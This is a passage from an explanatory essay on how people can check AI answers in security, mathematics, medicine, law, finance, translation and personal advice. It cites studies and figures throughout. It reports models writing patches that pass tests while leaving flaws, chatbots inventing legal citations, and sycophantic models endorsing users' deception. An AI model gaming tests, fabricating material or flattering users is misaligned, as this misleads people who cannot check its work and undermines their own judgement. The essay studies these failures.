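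Relying on tests alone is particularly risky for security. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models from the first half of 2026 repair six serious flaws in real software. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The researchers work for 1Password, a security company. They chose complicated flaws, so the models would presumably do better on routine repairs.

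### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematicians can get a much stronger guarantee. They can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. If the proof passes, the theorem holds in every case, including those nobody thought of. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains what can still go wrong. Lean has had at least one bug that undermined this guarantee. A more common worry is that the theorem in the code may not be the one people had in mind.

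By Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero.

This mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A true statement that was weaker than the intended one would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof and only somebody who read the statement carefully would notice the difference.

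Reading the statement can take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large class of mathematical structures. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, a family of exceptional cases, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a random slip in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

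Running the check can be difficult too. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking it, and he could finish only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are far smaller, but few mathematicians could have checked this one on their own equipment.

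A proof checker can also confirm a result that hardly anyone understands. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a written proof and a version for the proof checker Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) find the written proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that the solution is correct, because of the Lean version. They care at least as much about whether people can learn from a proof and build on it, which Lean doesn't measure.

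These tools do let people check more than they could before. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can now use AI to write Lean versions of their own papers. This is a good arrangement because the author of a theorem knows best what it is meant to state. When an AI writes both the paper and the Lean code, someone else has to work out the intended meaning.

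### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

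None of the three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the manuscripts did. People can check the other 400 or so only by reading them or by writing the Lean code themselves.

The code doesn't always cover the main result either. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw that a manuscript "came with a Lean proof" could easily assume that it did.

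Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but five weeks after the release, people had not yet done them systematically. The manuscripts are slow to read because, as Avigad and colleagues point out, most of the written proofs are impenetrable and many differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways.

Three withdrawals out of 722 may be an excellent record, but that count includes only the errors that somebody has found, and errors are harder to find in a proof that few people can follow.

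### A queue of security flaws

In software security, published figures show how much AI work is waiting at each stage. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find security flaws with its Claude models, including flaws in open-source software. An expert can check a reported flaw fairly easily by trying to reproduce it. Six outside security firms do this for Anthropic, judge how serious each flaw is, and write a report for the maintainers, who then have to fix the flaw.

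By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had found, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step". A month earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported about 6,000 reviewed over six months. At that pace, the firms would need more than two years to review the rest, even if the models found nothing new.

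Maintainers also have a queue. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records Anthropic's figures for May, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives the number of possible flaws found by then.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
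| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6%, but the number waiting for a fix tripled. Some of this backlog is just delay, since fixes take time and many of the reports were recent. But the models also report flaws much faster than people can review and fix them, even though experts can check this kind of AI output well.

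Other reports give a much lower number of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 217, with another 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers. These figures come from VulnCheck, a security company that has criticised the project. VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger and Anthropic's summary cover almost the same number of reports (5,083 and 5,087), so they differ mainly in how many they count as fixed.

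The ledger probably lags behind, since VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly listed flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

By either count, fixes are falling far behind the discovery of possible flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger showed 202 fixes in early September and the summary showed 421. Over the next two months, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the summary gained 208, while the models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

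Anthropic now passes some of the checking on to maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to them without a review by the outside firms. Projects can also sign up for a service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, that sends them reports no human has reviewed. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, published his results for 34 of Anthropic's reports in November. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones, and nine were still undecided. The share he confirmed is far below the outside firms' 94.2%, though one project can't show how reliable the reports are in general. Every false report also takes time that a maintainer could have spent fixing a real flaw.

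The two backlogs also carry different risks. A mathematics manuscript can go unread for years without hurting anyone, but any attacker who finds an unfixed security flaw can use it. Few attackers seem to have used the flaws in Anthropic's reports so far. VulnCheck has traced 442 of these flaws and knows of attacks on only two. However, those 442 are publicly listed, and the thousands still in the queue may be different.

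## What happens when only an expert can check the answer?

A programmer can test an AI's code by running it, but someone who asks an AI about a rash, an eviction or a pension has no similar test. A doctor, lawyer or financial adviser could usually check the answer, but people often ask an AI because these experts are expensive or hard to reach. The harm from a wrong answer then depends partly on how soon the mistake shows and whether people can spot it without the expert.

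| | Who could check the answer | When a mistake usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | A doctor, sometimes only after tests | Within days for an infection, or after years for a missed cancer |
| **Law** | A lawyer who knows that area of law | When an opponent or a judge objects |
| **Money** | An accountant or independent adviser | At the next tax return, or at retirement |
| **Learning** | A teacher | At the next test without AI |
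| **Translation** | Anyone who reads both languages | When the reader is confused and says so |

Many mistakes go unnoticed because bad advice often leads people to do nothing. A tenant who is wrongly told that she has no claim against her landlord doesn't go to court, where a judge could correct the mistake.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them and what to do about it. This was the largest study of its kind, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The study had 1,298 participants and used ten medical scenarios. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked. The researchers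 also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much better. A newer model working alone would probably choose the right course of action more than 56% of the time. But the 2024 models alone already identified the condition 94.9% of the time. When people used them, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on identifying the condition and about 12 on deciding what to do. More medical knowledge would hardly have reduced the larger drop. A newer chatbot would have to be better at getting the relevant facts from people and making its answer clear. It may well be, but exam results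 can't confirm it, because Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people.

Their experiment measured how often people ended up with the right answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested more directly whether people can recognise a wrong one. They collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and 44% fell into the "low accuracy" group.

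Ninety-six members of the public then rated a mixture of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they would be about as likely to follow them. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

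One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix his subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. The AI's answer was that surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed". Someone who doesn't know what causes the condition could easily think the AI's answer was more careful than the doctor's.

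The label "low accuracy" makes the result look a little worse than it is. It included answers that one physician accepted and the other three marked "maybe", so participants weren't always missing a clear error. A current model would give fewer bad answers, but that wouldn't make the rest easier to notice, and people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them.

### How much a doctor can check

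For most complaints, asking a doctor is probably a good way to check an AI's diagnosis, but on very hard cases the doctor may be less accurate than the AI. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that tested the company's system MAI-DxO on simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and a group of physicians started with limited information, then asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. The AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

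iNews24's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a Korean news report, adds that there were 304 of the very hard cases, and that physicians without reference materials got 22% of them right. MAI-DxO works like a panel of doctors, with several AI participants proposing diagnoses, debating them and choosing tests before they agree on an answer. Some of the checking therefore happens inside the system, where the patient can't see it.

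These figures imply that a doctor who always preferred her own diagnosis when she disagreed with the AI on such a case would make her patients worse off. The AI was wrong in 17% of cases, so the doctor can have been right when the AI was wrong in at most 17%. At that maximum, the AI was right when the doctor was wrong in 64%. So when exactly one of them has the right diagnosis, it is the AI at least 79% of the time, however much their mistakes overlap.

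The doctor may still be a useful checker. The 36% is how often doctors found the diagnosis themselves, and confirming a diagnosis can be much easier than thinking of it. A doctor who would never have considered a rare disease can order a test for it once someone suggests it.

The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists. iNews24 reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would give cases this difficult to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

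Microsoft's result is compatible with Bean and colleagues', though the two look very different. MAI-DxO is a newer and more elaborate system, and it could request any finding from a case file that doctors had already put together. Someone at home has to decide which symptoms to mention, may not know which ones matter, and can't order a blood test. An AI that diagnoses extremely well from a case file might therefore help an anxious person with a phone much less than the 83% figure suggests.

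### Acting on legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 short legal problems based on questions people had asked online about UK traffic, planning and property law. GPT-4o answered each problem, and so did a lawyer who specialised in the subject. Participants read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

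Fifty people who weren't told the source rated GPT-4o's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new participants, the gap was smaller but in the same direction (7.08 against 6.82). Another fifty people who were told the source rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30.

Participants only slightly preferred the AI advice. The high ratings for both kinds matter more, because participants felt confident acting on advice that most of them presumably couldn't assess. In one problem, a council has rejected a homeowner's coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o cited two Acts of Parliament and recommended complying. The lawyer said that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height rules, whatever its colour or material, unless the house is listed or stands in a conservation area or national park. If the lawyer is right, someone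 who followed GPT-4o's advice might put up a timber fence and never find out that they didn't need to.

Another problem mentions a ticket under section 5 of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o used that name and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and so gave a different account of the offence. Someone who misnames the law in a question is unlikely to notice that the answer repeats the mistake.

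In a third experiment, 110 people guessed which answers came from GPT-4o and which from a lawyer. They did better than chance, unlike the participants in the medical experiment. This may not protect them much from wrong answers, because someone can recognise a chatbot's style without knowing whether what it says about planning law is correct.

### Lawyers who could have checked

Expertise doesn't help if the expert doesn't check the AI's work. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI invented material, typically citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 such decisions by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real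 Court Records*).

An invented case is about the easiest legal mistake to catch, because anyone can look up a citation with a free tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, without legal training. Lawyers also have strong reasons to check, because judges have fined and publicly criticised them for such mistakes. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

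Some lawyers may have thought their software had done the checking, because specialised legal research tools look up real documents before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found these tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Today's versions probably do better, but the courts still expect lawyers to check the answers themselves.

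The database can't show what share of lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". The database also misses fabrications that nobody notices or that no judge writes about. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes a few decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and that he doesn't try to count every fake citation.

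The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits mostly better AI models and tools, but part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The quarterly figures imply that about 940 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin presumably added the others later, and he may still find more from 2026.

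If invented cases do become rare, the remaining mistakes will be harder to check. Hicks lists three of them:

- The AI may cite a real case for a point it doesn't support. Someone has to read the case carefully to find out.
- It may rely on a decision that a later court has overturned. Commercial services track this, but they come with paid subscriptions.
- It may make a weak argument or concede something that the client didn't need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

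According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes made the last two kinds of mistake in tests of AI-written briefs. A self-represented person can use the free tool to rule out invented cases, but may then trust the rest of the brief too much.

Legal arguments in court get a check that medical advice lacks, because a lawyer's opponent is paid to find faults in them. Even if the lawyer doesn't check the AI's work, someone competent may read it closely. Nobody has a similar reason to look for faults in what a chatbot says about a rash. Most legal advice also lacks this check because it never reaches a court, such as advice about a homeowner's fence.

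### Advice that takes thirty years to test

Ruth can check the fees and tax limits in her pension plan, but she would need an independent adviser to tell her whether the plan suits her age, income and tolerance for risk, and even the adviser wouldn't know what markets will do.

Small differences in a plan can matter a lot. Suppose Ruth saves £200 a month for thirty years. At a return of 5% a year after fees, she would end up with about £166,000. If the AI chose a similar fund with fees one percentage point higher, she would end up with about £139,000. She would lose £27,000, about a sixth of her pension, even though no single statement in the plan looked wrong.

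Waiting for the result wouldn't reveal the mistake. If returns on shares typically vary by about 15 percentage points from year to year, luck alone can easily move a thirty-year average by nearly three points in either direction, which is enough to hide the one-point loss from the higher fee. Ruth could retire comfortably on the worse plan and recommend the AI to her friends. She would see the loss only if she compared her fund with a cheaper one that held the same shares, and if she knew to do that, she could have done it before investing.

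Tax mistakes may come to light sooner if a tax office queries the return, but a missed deduction usually goes unnoticed because officials have no reason to point it out. In older research that Schneiders and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models could answer tax-law questions with high accuracy when given the right legal texts and careful instructions, but not as well as an expert tax lawyer. Other work they cite found that language models struggled to retrieve even basic financial information reliably. AI has improved since then and can now easily look up a fee.

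People asking about money also can't rely on their own experience as much as they can with health. Most people have had many colds and know roughly how one should go, but they retire only once.

### Why a learner is a poor judge of teaching

Ruth might decide to learn Hungarian so that she can check her own letters. If she asks an AI to teach her, she has the same problem, because she can't tell whether its explanation of a verb ending is right unless she already knows the ending. She might spend months practising a mistake that a Hungarian teacher would notice at once.

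Students can also mistake an easy explanation for a good one. In Shekar and colleagues' medical experiments, people said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors', rating them about 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with about 4.3 for the doctors'. They rated the low-accuracy answers as high as the accurate ones. The experiments used patients' questions, not lessons, but a student who follows every step of a wrong explanation would probably feel equally satisfied.

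Even a correct explanation may teach a student very little. If an AI writes her essay, or solves an equation while she watches, the work may be excellent and she may still be unable to do it alone. A teacher who marks only the homework can miss this, because what the student has learned has to be checked separately.

Learners can do part of this check themselves. Ruth could wait a day and then try to write ten sentences from memory, without the AI. This would show how much she had retained, but she would still need a textbook or a Hungarian speaker to check whether the sentences were right. A mathematics student with an answer key could check that alone.

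Students probably learn more when an AI explains things or sets them exercises than when it does the work for them, because they still have to do the thinking. To confirm this, a school would have to give similar students different kinds of help and then test them all without AI. It couldn't confirm it by asking students how much they liked the lessons.

### Getting help with an unreadable translation

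More people can check a translation than can check medical or legal work, because anyone who reads both languages can do it. But the people who most need a translation often don't know such a person. As described earlier, Ki and colleagues found that certain aids helped English speakers judge Spanish translations, and that a table of questions and answers helped most.

A more tempting aid is to ask another AI whether the translation is good. Ki and colleagues also showed some participants a language model's short written assessment of each translation. These participants made the right decision about 69% of the time, compared with 77% for those who saw the table. They rated the assessment just as helpful as the table, at 4.39 out of 5. But after reading it, they changed a right decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 8% for the table.

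The table may have worked better because it gave people something they could judge for themselves. If "isolate for ten days" in the original becomes "isolate for two days" when the translation is turned back into English, an English speaker can see the problem. If she is given a confident assessment in English instead, she can't check that any more than she could check the translation.

Translating the Spanish back into English can also mislead, because a mistake on the way back can make a good translation look bad or hide an error in the Spanish by cancelling it out. Ki and colleagues review earlier studies, which found mixed results. In one, back-translation made people more confident without making their decisions more accurate. In another, set in medical care, it helped people catch critical errors better than an automatic quality score did.

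The experiment was probably easier than real life in one respect. Five bilingual people judged which translations were safe to share, and they agreed only moderately, but the researchers chose twenty examples on which agreement was high. Ruth's letter could contain sentences that even two Hungarian speakers would disagree about, such as a joke that one finds charming and the other rude.

She can easily get an expert's help by sending the English original with the translation and saying that the translation was done by machine. If her cousin reads some English, or knows someone who does, he can compare the two when something looks odd. He is more likely to check if he knows that the wording isn't hers.

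### When the alternative is no expert at all

Many of the people whose court filings cited invented cases were representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer. If AI is right more often than whatever they would otherwise use, they may be better off relying on it, even though they can't check it and a good lawyer would be more reliable. The same goes for someone who can't afford a doctor.

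This is a strong argument, but an AI that is right more often than people can still leave them worse off if its mistakes do more harm than theirs. Suppose half of a group of people with worrying symptoms make the right decision on their own. Each person gains a point for a right decision and loses a point for a wrong one, so the average score is zero. Now suppose a person loses two points when an AI's advice is wrong, because people trust it and wait longer before trying something else. The AI would then have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to leave them better off. At 60%, it would do harm, despite being more accurate than they were. If its mistakes were no worse than their own, anything above 50% would be an improvement.

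People using an AI may be far less accurate than the AI is alone, and it is their accuracy that matters here. In Bean and colleagues' study, the chatbots alone identified relevant conditions about 95% of the time, but people who used them did no better than people who used their usual sources. On that evidence, a 2024 chatbot didn't make someone without a doctor more accurate, though it may have saved her time. The argument for using a current chatbot would be much stronger if it asks better questions, and the experiment would be fairly simple to repeat.

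The alternative to using AI also differs between tasks. For a letter to Budapest, it may be a letter in English that the cousin can't read. A translation with a few mistakes is probably better than that, and a mistake about the weather hurts nobody. For medical instructions, a mistake about a dose could be worse than no translation, because a patient with no instructions would at least know to ask. If Ruth's employer offers a standard pension plan with low fees, she already has a decent alternative, and an AI's plan would have to be better than that one, which is harder than improving on no plan.

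People without access to an expert usually can't tell whether AI leaves them better off, because they don't see what would have happened without it. To find out, researchers have to compare large groups with and without AI. Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test MAI-DxO on real patients. Those patients will already have hospital doctors around them, so even an excellent result wouldn't show how well AI serves someone at home who can't get an appointment.

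## What can be checked when there is no agreed right answer?

Ruth has quarrelled with her sister over who should look after their mother, and she asks an AI whether to apologise. A doctor could correct an AI's mistake about a rash, but no profession has an agreed answer to Ruth's question.

People disagree about what a good result would be. One of Ruth's friends wants her to keep the peace with her sister, and another wants her to stand up for herself. The full result also comes late, since an apology that works this week may leave her resentful for years. And if the sisters make up, nobody can know whether they would have made up anyway. Waiting helps with late results but not with the other two problems. An experiment can show what would have happened otherwise, but only on average, and only once people have agreed on what to measure.

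### What a trial of a therapy chatbot can establish

Psychiatrists have standard questionnaires for symptoms such as low mood, so researchers can run experiments on emotional support. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list.

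Among people who used Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Depression often lifts with time, and people tend to sign up for a trial when they feel worst. To account for this, the trial compared users with people on a waiting list, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users improved more. Therabot was therefore better than waiting, but this comparison can't show whether it was better than a therapist, a self-help book or a daily text message from a nurse.

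A trial also can't show whether the chatbot helped a particular person. Suppose a chatbot lowers depression scores by 5 points on average, compared with a waiting list. That could mean everyone improved by 5 points, or that three-quarters of users improved by 8 and the rest got worse by 4. A user can't find out which group she is in, because nobody knows how she would have done on the waiting list. Judging whether a single reply helped her is even harder, because she received hundreds over several weeks.

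A trial of this size can also miss rare but serious harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 500, and about half of the 210 adults used it, the chance that no such case would occur in the trial would be roughly four in five. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health", according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

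The result also applies only to Therabot. Its developers trained it on material they based on established therapy and consulted psychologists and psychiatrists throughout. According to Psychiatric News, Heinz and his colleagues point out that companion chatbots get no such training or evaluation for serious symptoms. Most of the 16% of US adults who had used AI for their mental health presumably used a general-purpose chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about the chatbots they used.

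### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

Companies can easily find out whether users liked an answer, for example by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under it. Users' reactions tell a company most of what it needs to know about a joke or a logo. They are a poor check on advice about a quarrel, because people enjoy being told they are right even when they are wrong.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested what flattery does to people who ask for advice. The 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, one of which had participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI. People who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right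 and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

Some of the flattered people were probably in the right and had nothing to apologise for. But the experimenters chose who got flattery without regard to who deserved it, so the merits of people's cases can't explain the higher ratings.

Ruth can run one check that doesn't require a right answer. In a new conversation, she can describe the same quarrel as if she were her sister, and ask again. If the AI sides with whoever is asking, its support for Ruth is no evidence that she is right. If it reaches the same verdict both times, it may still be wrong, but it isn't just agreeing with her. The check works only if she can describe her sister's side fairly, which people in the middle of a quarrel often can't do.

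### Looking for signs that people have stopped deciding

A reader of a transcript might be able to tell whether Ruth is still making up her own mind about her sister, even though nobody can tell from it what she ought to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Who's in Charge?*, searching 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead people to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make personal decisions for them, such as what to write to a partner.

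One Claude model filtered out conversations with no bearing on these questions, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the potential for such harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of these grades were within one level of the grades humans gave. That test is lenient on a four-level scale, because a grader who always chose "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

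Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in some areas than in others.

| Subject of the conversation | Share with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
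| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

Software made up about 40% of all the conversations. It is also the area where people can most easily check an answer, by running the code. Some of this pattern follows from the definitions, though, since the researchers were looking for personal and moral decisions, and few people ask a coding assistant about those.

Many users in the flagged conversations asked for what the AI gave them. Some asked "am I wrong" or "does he love me", and the AI replied with confident verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. Others asked for messages to send to someone they were dating, and the AI wrote them in full, with instructions such as how many hours to wait before sending. In experiments, people object to machines making moral decisions, but in conversations where users relied heavily on the AI's moral judgement,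 they nearly always asked for it and seldom argued with it. These users are a small minority, so they may be the people who object least to this.

Handing over a decision isn't harmful in itself, since someone who struggles to write may get a message that expresses exactly what she feels. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message and told the AI "it wasn't me". They found actions that went against the user's own values in about one conversation in 5,600, and users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs in about one in 2,100. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, and a user whose message ended a friendship may never go back to tell the chatbot.

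The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Users can mark an AI down for a mistake they have noticed, but most of those who had come to believe something false still believed it.

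Only some users rate conversations, and we can't tell from the ratings whether the same people would have liked a more reserved answer even better. They do show why training an AI to maximise them would be risky. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model Anthropic uses in training to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that encouraged people to give up their own judgement. So this part of the training did not seem to make the problem worse, but it did not correct it either.

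### Which research idea is better?

Researchers also have to make choices that nobody can check at the time, such as which project to spend the next six months on. AI companies want to use AI for safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some of that work is easy to score. The forum user frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, gives the example of making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. But people still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and some questions can't be scored at all, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models that don't exist yet.

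Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can judge proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each question, an AI compared two proposals and passed if it preferred the one the researchers preferred.

The researchers themselves often disagreed, so Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases.

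| Preferences included | Estimated agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, where the researcher was strongly confident | 68% |
| The final test, which also required a gap of at least two points | 77% |

Before they talked, researchers agreed with one another only slightly more often than if they had tossed coins. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

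The final test had 92 pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers on 60% of them. With so few pairs, guessing would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so even this result is weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

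Newer models have not clearly improved on this. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), which also reports that two other newer models scored near chance. Luck affects the results so much that Astra's score probably doesn't mean its judgement is worse than random guessing.

Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that matched the researchers every time would only have shown that it shared their opinions. An earlier project, *TastyBench*, judged models against a later outcome, how quickly papers gained citations. Leading models were bad at predicting this too. But *TastyBench* suggests that citations are probably a poor measure of good research, and a fashionable paper can gain them faster than an important one.

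### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

These results bear on a dispute about how far AI has come. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They point to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but expert reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers.

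If they are right, AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to how well it can advise Ruth about her sister. The opposing view is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones. To solve hard problems, a model has to learn to consider alternatives, notice when evidence doesn't fit and abandon a bad approach early. People need the same habits to plan research or give advice. On this view, AI's open-ended work may lag behind, but it improves for the same reasons.

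*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for carry-over. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, a model chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. The test measured how much computing the model needed to match a human expert's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. Few people would have called designing good experiments a routine skill, because it takes judgement.

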